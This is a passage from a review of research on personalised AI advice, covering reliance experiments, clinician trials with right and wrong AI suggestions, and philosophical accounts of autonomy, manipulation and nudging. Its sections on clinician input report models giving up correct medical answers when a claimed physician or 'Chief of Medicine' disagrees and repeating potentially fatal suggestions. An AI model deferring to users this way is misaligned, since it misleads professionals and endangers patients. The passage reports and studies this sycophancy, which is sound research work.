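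Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54–60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed this share. On a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, tailoring in a neutral tone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. This may be because the analogies made the answers longer without adding anything about the budget. Participants who rated their knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more, which is another sign that measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. The budget question had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the assistant too much.

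### Accepting impossible suggestions

Akbulut and colleagues included wrong advice in their five-day trial of chatbots for relationship advice, which compared personalisation through memory, personalisation through a survey-based profile and no personalisation. After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised 10 cents for each physically possible use, plus $2 if all 20 were possible. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting how many of the second ten each person copied.

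| Extra suggestions accepted, compared with no personalisation | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible (out of 10) | 0.12 (d = 0.05) | 0.17 (d = 0.07) |
| Plausible (out of 10) | 0.48 (d = 0.17) | 0.28 (d = 0.10) |

All four effect sizes (d) are small, and only the increase in plausible suggestions with memory was statistically significant. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance and did not correct it for the number of outcomes they tested, so the result could easily be due to chance.

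It is also too early to conclude that memory increased acceptance of good suggestions only. The standard error for impossible suggestions implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 fewer to 0.5 more accepted, so memory could have increased acceptance of both kinds by the same amount.

A more basic limitation of the task is that the suggestions were not tailored. Everyone saw the same list, which the researchers had prepared in advance. The trial therefore tested whether five days with a personalised chatbot made people less critical of generic suggestions on an unrelated subject, not whether they would accept a wrong answer tailored to their own circumstances. The researchers also did not record what people would have written without the suggestions, so they could not calculate relative AI reliance or self-reliance. Some of the "impossible" uses were also debatable. For example, a straightened,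 magnetised steel paperclip can replace a compass needle, so a person who accepted that suggestion was not necessarily over-relying.

### Familiarity over days and weeks

After each session, participants in the same trial rated whether they would act on the chatbot's advice that day, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first session, the ratings were 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive.

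That explanation doesn't fit the memory group well, because its chatbot had no memories to use in the first session. But it had the same instructions on how to personalise as the survey group's chatbot, and the wording of those instructions may have put people off. Since the two groups' ratings were similarly low, the wording may also explain much of the survey group's result.

Willingness to act on the advice then rose in all three groups. It rose fastest in the survey group, and by the fifth day the gap between that group and the untailored group had roughly halved. Repeated use was also the main influence on how close, competent and useful the chatbot seemed. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot and the topic changed daily, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of repeated use from other changes during the week.

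The rising ratings don't show that people learned how reliable the chatbot was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students adjusted their reliance on an assistant when they got feedback after each conversation. Without feedback, repeated use did not change their reliance, and the assistant was about equally persuasive however accurate it had been. People who ask for relationship advice seldom get quick, clear feedback on whether it was right.

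A longer trial also found that memory had little effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. For a random half of the participants, they gave the chatbot summaries of past conversations and instructions to use them. They also varied the topic, emotional or political, and how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship, for example by expressing emotions or claiming to have had personal experiences.

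People noticed the chatbot's memory. Those whose chatbot had memory gave it an average of 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 among those whose chatbot didn't. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their wellbeing. But it moved their view of the chatbot 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.5), and made AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious to them.

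The chatbot's manner had a much larger effect. Versions that tried to form a relationship moved people 14.5 points towards "friend" compared with versions that avoided one. Even when the chatbot had no memory, the versions that tried to form a relationship seemed 13 points more personalised to users.

Seeing an assistant as a friend might make people question it less, but the trial didn't test this. It measured reliance by combining people's wish to talk to the chatbot between sessions with whether they said they had used its information or advice, which doesn't show whether the advice was right. Reliance by this measure was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed politics, so the subject may affect how much people rely on a chatbot.

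### Writing with suggestions from one's own highlights

The clearest sign that personalisation can increase reliance comes from a small writing experiment. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 46 people who read two opposing articles on a topic such as social media, highlighted passages of their choice and wrote an essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The suggestions drew only on the highlighted passages for 24 people and on the full articles for the other 22. Everyone knew which method their assistant used.

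| | Suggestions from own highlights | Suggestions from full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| AI suggestions accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Essay words left unchanged from the AI | 92% | 71% |
| Edits | 588 | 1,847 |
| Essay length in words | 415 | 515 |
| Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 4.39 | 5.38 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 3.72 | 4.80 |
| Credit given to oneself (1–7) | 4.64 | 5.42 |

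All of these differences were statistically significant. The two groups were about equally satisfied and rated the AI's performance similarly.

Qin and colleagues think that participants came to use highlighting for "feeding the AI" rather than for understanding the articles. In the personalised group, people who highlighted more also accepted a larger share of the suggestions and felt less ownership of their essays. The researchers did not vary how much people highlighted, so these results don't show that highlighting caused either outcome.

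The averages also suggest that people with personalised suggestions did not use much more AI text. Multiplying essay length by the share left unchanged gives roughly 380 words from the AI with personalised suggestions and 365 without. The number of words people wrote or revised themselves differed more, at about 30 with personalised suggestions and 150 without. Personalisation may have led people to stop earlier, once the AI had produced enough text for an essay.

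People relied more on tailored suggestions, but not necessarily too much. The researchers did not score the essays or plant errors in the suggestions, and people who had already chosen their material while reading may have had less reason to edit. The groups were also small, and the share of unchanged AI text varied much more among people with untailored suggestions, so a few of them who wrote mostly for themselves could account for much of the difference.

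### Why the results differ

Personalisation had the largest effect in the writing experiment, where people chose the material the AI used to write text for them. This makes sense, because the tailoring changed the content people could use. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailoring changed only how the assistant explained fixed arguments, and in the paperclip task everyone got the same suggestions.

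The incentives also differed. Accepting AI text let people finish the essay sooner, and nobody lost money for leaving it unchanged. In the paperclip task, people expected to lose a bonus if they included an impossible use, so they had a reason to check.

"Reliance" meant keeping AI text in one study, copying impossible ideas in another and changing a decision in a third. The stock-ranking experiment, where facts about people's lives helped move them towards the AI's ranking, also had no right answer. None of these studies measured both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for tailored and untailored advice. To do so, researchers could ask people questions with known answers, record their first answers, then give them right advice on some questions and wrong advice on others, varying only whether it was tailored. They would also need a separate test in which a personalised assistant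 generated its own answers, to count how often it agreed with a mistake the person had already made.

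## What does tailored advice do to professional decisions?

Professionals make decisions for other people, and they have to meet standards of evidence that don't apply to private choices such as which film to watch. A physician, for example, needs a medical reason to choose one treatment over another. Professionals also form habits because they make similar decisions repeatedly, and a habit that fitted the evidence fifteen years ago may not fit it now.

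Medical researchers have often tested how people respond to right and wrong AI advice. The experiments on clinicians described below varied whether clinicians had AI advice, whether it was right, or what form it took. None tailored the advice to the clinician's preferences. The closest evidence on personalisation comes from tests of how a model's answer changes when it receives a clinician's opinion or job title.

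### The client's case and the professional's habits

Advice can be tailored to the client's case, to the habits of the professional who asks for it, or to both. Tailoring it to the case is part of doing the job well. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people about AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One medical interviewee said that "the best clinicians personalize their decisions around the patient".

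These invented examples show the difference:

| | Fact about the case | Habit of the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | The patient has weak kidneys | Usually starts with drug A |
| Lawyer | The client wants a trial | Usually settles |
| Recruiter | The job requires fluent Polish | Rarely interviews people with a career break |
| Financial adviser | The client needs the money in two years | Likes technology shares |
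| Manager | The night shift is short of staff | Promotes people from her old department |

Two physicians who asked an assistant about the same patient should get the same answer if it based its recommendations only on the facts of the case. If it also took the physicians' habits into account, the patient's treatment would depend partly on which physician he saw. Treatment already varies between physicians without AI, but guidelines exist partly to reduce that variation.

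Some habits do matter to the case. A surgeon who has done one operation 500 times and the alternative five times has good reason to prefer the familiar one, because her experience affects the patient's risk. The physician's preference for A is different because a tablet works the same way whoever prescribes it.

A preference can also outlast the reasons for it. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed research. Much of the most useful work on AI and education then began to appear as preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and as reports from AI companies. The tool left these out for months without reporting an error, while colleagues kept emailing papers it should have found.

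This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Illingworth also wrote the rule deliberately, so it was customisation rather than something the tool inferred. But the physician would find it just as hard to notice that her literature alert had left out the trial of B.

### When does AI advice help clinicians?

The benefit is clearest when clinicians can quickly check what the AI has found. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. In a colonoscopy trial, software marked possible growths so that doctors could look at them again. This raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

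A diagnosis that draws on a patient's whole history is harder to check. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) later gave the same cases to 70 clinicians. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The 75% was the average for the initial answers of the clinicians who answered first, so some of that group's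 improvement may have come from considering the case a second time.

Few studies have measured how AI advice affects patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. They also describe a project in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which reviewers judged that the AI had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of 1,469 visits. Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final medical notes. In 118 visits, the reviewers found that an existing risk had been fully dealt with. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days.

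### What happens when the advice is wrong?

The best-known evidence of automation bias among clinicians is an older experiment, which Sánchez also reviews. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
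|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Real screening software is wrong much less often than the suggestions in this experiment were, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment also can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. In another experiment, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

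In another older experiment, advice from a systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

Clinicians may be no more inclined to defer to a machine than to a person. Sánchez describes a study in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. An AI can also mislead by failing to point something out. In a small study of ten breast-screening readers, median sensitivity to the cancers the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

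Training does not necessarily prevent these mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

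The physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. That estimate includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, and the physicians might have done even worse without it.

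### When a citation seems to support the answer

Many clinical assistants cite sources so that physicians can check the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. The study's assistant, CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook, then answers with links to the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

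Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The effect of a citation that seemed supportive depended on whether CORA was right:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when only CORA was right | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Held firm when only the physician was right | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

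A source can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. The physician's AI assistant might cite a guideline that recommends drug A for her patient's condition, and she might take this as support for prescribing it, even if the guideline doesn't cover patients with weak kidneys. If the assistant also favoured sources like those she had used before, it could find many passages like this.

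The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions, so the true percentages could be quite different. The researchers also did not randomly assign which answers would seem well supported. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to switch. To show that the citations caused the switching, researchers would need to randomly attach good, irrelevant or no citations to right and wrong answers.

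### One recommendation or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found no sign that offering physicians several options led to better decisions, though it might seem a good way to keep them thinking for themselves. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers' AI used data from similar past patients to estimate the risk of death under 12 combinations of these treatments, so its advice was tailored to the patient but not to the physician.

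In records from 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' treatments, but they were significantly worse in some kinds of complex case. The researchers chose six complex cases for an experiment with 228 critical-care physicians. A panel of five experts had scored every possible treatment. The AI showed each physician one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also handled one case without AI.

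| Form of advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Does not apply |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice significantly changed physicians' performance compared with no advice. But physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid, and far better than the AI's recommendations would have done alone.

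Physicians seem to have managed this by adapting the AI's recommendation. When it was poor, they tended to pick a neighbouring plan, such as one with slightly more or less fluid, and these plans were optimal much more often than plans that differed more from the recommendation. When it was good, they picked neighbouring plans less often. They still made some mistakes, since they chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more often than unaided physicians did, whether or not it was good.

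A recommendation that differed from a physician's own plan may have prompted her to think again. One participant felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven participants wrote that the AI made them think harder, but five of them were in the group that received a single recommendation. If this explanation is right, tailoring recommendations to a physician's habits could remove the benefit, because she would have less reason to reconsider if the assistant recommended what she usually does.

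Other kinds of information might help in other ways. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they treated sepsis cases with eight kinds of AI information, such as what was unusual about a patient or what other doctors had done. Different kinds prompted different steps, including resolving contradictions and considering alternatives. The physician's AI assistant could therefore show her what her colleagues prescribe for patients with weak kidneys, instead of what she usually prescribes.

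### When the model knows what the clinician thinks

A clinician's opinion can change the advice an AI gives. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 published cases. They ran some models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. The clinician was either an expert whose list included the right diagnosis or an inexperienced one whose list left it out.

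With the expert's reasoning, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the right diagnosis was on the expert's list. With the inexperienced clinician's reasoning, they included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o did 29.8 points worse, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 was less affected when it had more time to reason.

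The models also repeated some of the inexperienced clinician's dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that experts rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. On average, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal suggestions, but often inconsistently, with only 5% coming up in more than half of 20 runs.

Lopez and colleagues call it "content steering" when the clinician's ideas reappear in the model's answer as if the model had reached them independently. Everett and colleagues found something similar in their trial of 70 clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The sample was small and the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, but the difference is very large.

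A model may also defer to a user's profession. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) used 500 medical questions to test five models for medical sycophancy, which means giving up a correct medical answer in favour of a user's false claim. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 9.0% of the time if the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% of the time if the user was a layperson. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians.

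The rate at which models gave in varied widely, from 0.5% to 20.8% for users who claimed to be physicians. Putting the verified answer in the prompt reduced the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so the physician's AI assistant might give in even after finding the trial of B.

These users mentioned their profession as they made the false claim. An assistant with memory could recall a user's profession in every conversation, but Ping and colleagues did not test whether a stored note has the same effect.

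The rank of the person disagreeing can matter even more. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) put nine models from 2024 and 2025 under three rounds of pressure after they had answered correctly. By the third round, GPT-4o had abandoned 16% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check them, and 96% when a "Chief of Medicine" disagreed. Across all the kinds of pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 80% of theirs. GPT-4o had the highest initial accuracy of the nine, so medical knowledge did not guarantee that a model would keep its correct answers.

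In all these tests, the clinician's opinion was part of the conversation. A note in memory could put a similar opinion into the prompt months later, without the physician typing it. The note would usually be shorter than the reasoning Lopez and colleagues supplied, so it might have less influence. But the physician would be less likely to realise that the assistant had used her opinion.

### Advice that confirms a first view

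An AI that repeats a clinician's opinion misleads her most if she takes its agreement as independent support. Suppose a clinician is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers, and an assistant that works independently is right on 80%. Both are right on 56% of questions (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2), so when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time (56/62).

Now suppose the assistant repeats the physician's opinion on half of the questions, chosen at random, and works independently on the rest. They agree on 81% of all questions and are both right on 63%, so when they agree, they are right only 78% of the time, not much better than her own 70%. She can't see which answers are repeats, so she may treat every agreement as 90% reliable.

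In the dermatology experiment, physicians corrected their wrong answers only when the AI, CORA, had the right one. Physicians began with a wrong answer 215 times. CORA was right in 171 of these cases, and the physicians switched to its answer in 110. In the 44 cases where CORA was also wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer. CORA did not have access to the physicians' opinions, so it could not have adopted their errors. A sycophantic assistant would increase the number of cases in which both are wrong, by adopting errors that an independent one would have avoided.

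Physicians in the experiment also sometimes held to their first view. In 61 of the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected them, they did not switch to its right answer. They may have had trouble accepting that they were wrong, or seen no good evidence for CORA's answer. The researchers who ran the 2024 GPT-4 trial proposed that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this.

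*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review article, describes research in which physicians were better at accepting correct suggested diagnoses than at rejecting incorrect ones. The review says that suggestions may lead physicians to favour information that confirms their existing beliefs. This is weak evidence about tailored advice, because physicians could accept a wrong suggestion without already believing it.

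*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* found that across 102,059 online medical visits in everyday practice, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They could see the list when they chose, so the figure doesn't show how often they would have made the same diagnosis without it.

### Law, hiring, finance and management

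The clinical results may not apply to other professions. A panel of experts can often agree on the best treatment for a written case, but it may be impossible to know whether a lawyer should have settled or whether a rejected candidate would have done well. Professionals outside medicine may also get less feedback on their mistakes.

Only two of the 16 people Yu and Talwalkar interviewed worked in law. One of them, discussing scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a score. The other side in a case therefore has an interest in how an AI reached its advice. If the advice also depended on notes about the judge's or prosecutor's past decisions, the defence would need access to those notes too. Interviews can show why professionals do or don't use AI, but not whether tailoring makes their decisions better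 or worse.

Two of the experiments on tailored and history-based advice involved business or financial decisions. In Yang's staffing test, models resisted or altered a message that went against the earlier discussion, but the test used a simulated executive instead of a real manager. Participants in the stock-ranking experiment made hypothetical investments for themselves, whereas a financial adviser has to consider a client's goals and can lose the client by misjudging them.

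Hiring would be a good setting for a direct test. Researchers could have an independent panel score invented candidates on their suitability for a job, then ask recruiters to rank the same candidates. All the recruiters would receive AI advice based on the job's requirements, but for a random half the advice would also take their past choices into account. If that half ranked less suitable candidates higher than the other recruiters did, the difference would show the harm done by tailoring advice to past choices, separately from the effect of using AI.

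### Do professionals lose skills?

A professional who uses AI every day may get worse at working without it. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one study that tested this directly in physicians. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, where doctors had started using software that points out possible growths during colonoscopies.

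The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The endoscopists may have come to depend on the software to direct their attention. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use it, and the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods. The season or other changes at the centres could also have contributed to the drop. Three months is too short to show whether it lasted, and skill in spotting growths may fade differently from skill in diagnosis or legal argument.

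The software worked the same way for every endoscopist, so tailoring played no part in the result. A personalised assistant could affect a different skill, that of choosing between drugs. If it always suggested a physician's usual drug first, she would get less practice at comparing alternatives, and she might not notice any loss of skill until she had to choose without the assistant.

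## When does tailored advice undermine a person's autonomy?

A physician who gets out of practice at comparing drugs loses some autonomy along with the skill, because autonomy includes the ability to form one's own judgements. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes competence and authenticity as two conditions that philosophers often set for autonomy. Competent people can think through a choice, form an intention and act on it. Authentic values are those that people would endorse as their own on critical reflection. People don't have to reflect on every choice to be autonomous, as long as they could.

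These conditions concern only the individual, but autonomy also requires adequate options. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that other philosophers also consider what opportunities a person's surroundings offer. For example, a patient with good judgement and settled values still has little say over his treatment if his insurer pays for only one drug.

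Personalisation can strengthen or weaken all three. If an assistant leaves out trials whose patients differ from the physician's, she has more time to weigh the relevant ones. If it also leaves out the trial of drug B, she may reason well from a biased sample and still reach the wrong conclusion.

An assistant could support a person's values, for example by suggesting alcohol-free bars when a man who wants to drink less asks where to meet friends. A feed might instead give him tastes he would once have rejected, although the evidence for this is clearer in simulations than in data from real platforms. An assistant can also hold people to values they have given up by acting on preferences they had two years ago.

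A recommender can widen a reader's options by finding her an unfamiliar author, or narrow them by leaving out whole genres. People may stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who fails to reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Philosophers call this adaptive preference formation. Unlike the fox, who saw the grapes, a recommender's user may never learn what the system left out.

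Philosophers also disagree about which motives make an action autonomous. Bonicalzi and colleagues contrast accounts that require people to act from motives they recognise as their own with accounts that require them to respond to reasons other people could recognise. Suppose a man loves betting and, on reflection, is glad that he does. An app that finds him a new bet every evening helps him act on his own motives. But if he keeps betting after the rent money has gone, he is ignoring an obvious reason to stop, and on the second kind of account the app may be undermining his autonomy.

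### What makes influence manipulative?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits their vulnerabilities. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily find out. People usually do notice persuasion, which offers them reasons they can assess, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

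A vulnerability can be common, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear. In one of Susser and colleagues' examples, a psychiatrist's advertisements appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. The researchers would call this manipulative, but they see little risk of manipulation when a health website simply displays a doctor's contact details.

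Susser and colleagues locate the harm of manipulation in how a person decides, so it remains even if the decision turns out well. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be happy, but might also wonder what had changed them. By this reasoning, an assistant that secretly played on the physician's vanity to make her prescribe B would harm her even if B was the better drug. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, and the patient's safety might do so here.

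Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be obvious to its target. In one example, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and has had no plans for children, but she begins to have doubts. Defining manipulation as hidden would mean that nobody manipulated Zaire, even though the advertisements worked. Klenk adds that this definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is, and could encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies.

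Susser and colleagues had considered cases of open temptation. They suspect that the manipulator has usually tried and failed to hide the influence, which the target can then take into account. That explanation fits a salesman who fails to hide his tactics better than it fits Zaire, who understood the advertisements from the start and still couldn't escape their influence.

By Klenk's own definition, someone acts manipulatively if they:

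- (a) aim to make a person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- (b) disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk originally called this "careless influence", but changed the term to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan carefully. The newer version also covers systems that nobody designed to manipulate, since it depends on a system's function, not on anyone's intentions. Klenk argues that YouTube's "watch next" feature counts as manipulative because it selects whatever achieves its goal, regardless of whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

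On this view, even sound arguments can be manipulative. Klenk discusses a politician who uses them only because they win votes. By the same reasoning, chatbots that argue with facts because facts are the most persuasive tactic would be manipulative, even if every fact were correct.

Klenk acknowledges the risk of defining manipulation too broadly, since almost any system trained on user ratings might count as manipulative. However, Klenk does not consider manipulation always wrong, since parents often get young children to do things without showing them why.

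Manipulation may not always reduce autonomy either. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, which criticises Susser and colleagues on this point, argues that people can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, and that researchers need evidence to show a loss of autonomy. Even if the advertisements prompted Zaire's decision to have a child, it would be no less her own if she had thought about it for a year and fully endorsed her reasons.

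### Does all advice nudge?

Every adviser has to present one option first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call the arrangement of options "choice architecture". They define a nudge as any feature of that arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria can nudge customers by placing fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

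Sunstein (2024) argues that nobody can avoid choice architecture. A shop has to display some products where customers see them first, and a menu has to list dishes in some order. Television viewers are more likely to pick channel 2 or 3 than channel 150. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging*, adds that even the weather nudges people, so it makes sense to object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general. He also warns that abstractions such as autonomy and dignity cause confusion unless people apply them to concrete practices.

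The argument that some order is unavoidable is a good answer to anyone who demands completely neutral advice. If two drugs suit a patient equally well, the assistant still has to name one of them first. But the argument doesn't show that any particular order is acceptable, and Sunstein doesn't say that it does. The physician can accept that one drug has to come first and still object to an assistant that puts drug A there because its maker paid for the position. A recommender, unlike the weather, also adapts to a person's weaknesses.

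Sunstein accepts that some nudges are manipulative. According to Klenk, Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Klenk thinks this definition is too broad, because people often have good reasons to react without reflecting. Shouting "Stop!" at someone stepping in front of a bus doesn't invite reflection, but it isn't manipulative.

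Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. A nutrition label is open and encourages people to think. They find a cafeteria layout that steers people towards healthier food plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias in how they choose, though better health might justify it.

Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that personal data make nudges far more powerful. A speed hump is a simple nudge that treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances. Google Maps responds to the individual driver. If the driver ignores its route, it works out another from the car's new position and live traffic data. Yeung calls nudges of this kind hypernudges. They adjust continuously to the person's behaviour and to trends across the population, and they send data back to the company, which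 can reuse it elsewhere. A single hypernudge from Facebook can affect millions of people, while a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

Yeung separates the complaint that a company may use nudges for illegitimate purposes from the complaint that a nudge may bypass people's reasoning even when its purpose is good. Neither applies much to Google Maps, because the driver chose the destination and can recognise each suggestion as a suggestion. When a feed is designed to maximise watch time, the company has chosen the goal for the user.

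In experiments, tailoring political messages made them only slightly more persuasive, which casts doubt on Yeung's claim that hypernudges are extremely powerful. But most of those experiments tested single messages or short conversations, while a feed can keep adjusting to someone for years.

### Four cases

The three accounts would all condemn the psychiatrist's advertisements, but they diverge on more ordinary personalisation. The table applies them to four invented cases.

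| | Susser and colleagues: hidden exploitation? | Klenk: indifferent to reasons? | Yeung: hypernudge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remembered dietary need | No | Depends on how the assistant selects recipes | Barely |
| A feed that exploits boredom late at night | Only if someone intended it and the viewer can't easily tell | Yes | Yes |
| Advice framed around a user's fears | If the use of the fear is hidden | If the framing was chosen only because it works | If it adjusts to her responses |
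| An assistant that repeats a physician's habit | No, because nobody intends it | Depends on the assistant's function | Partly |

In the first case, a woman with coeliac disease told her assistant that she can't eat gluten, and it now suggests only recipes without wheat. She would endorse this, she can still ask for any recipe, and she can give more attention to deciding what she feels like eating. She could also easily work out why the assistant never suggests ordinary pasta.

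Klenk's definition gives a less certain answer. If the assistant picks recipes because they are safe for her, her reasons explain its choice. If its developers trained it only to earn high ratings, it might pick the same recipes, but her reasons would not have influenced the choice. Calling those recipes manipulative seems wrong, which supports the worry that the definition is too broad.

The case would also be different if she had never mentioned an illness and the assistant had inferred one from a week when she cooked for a guest. She would have lost options without knowing it, even though nobody had manipulated her.

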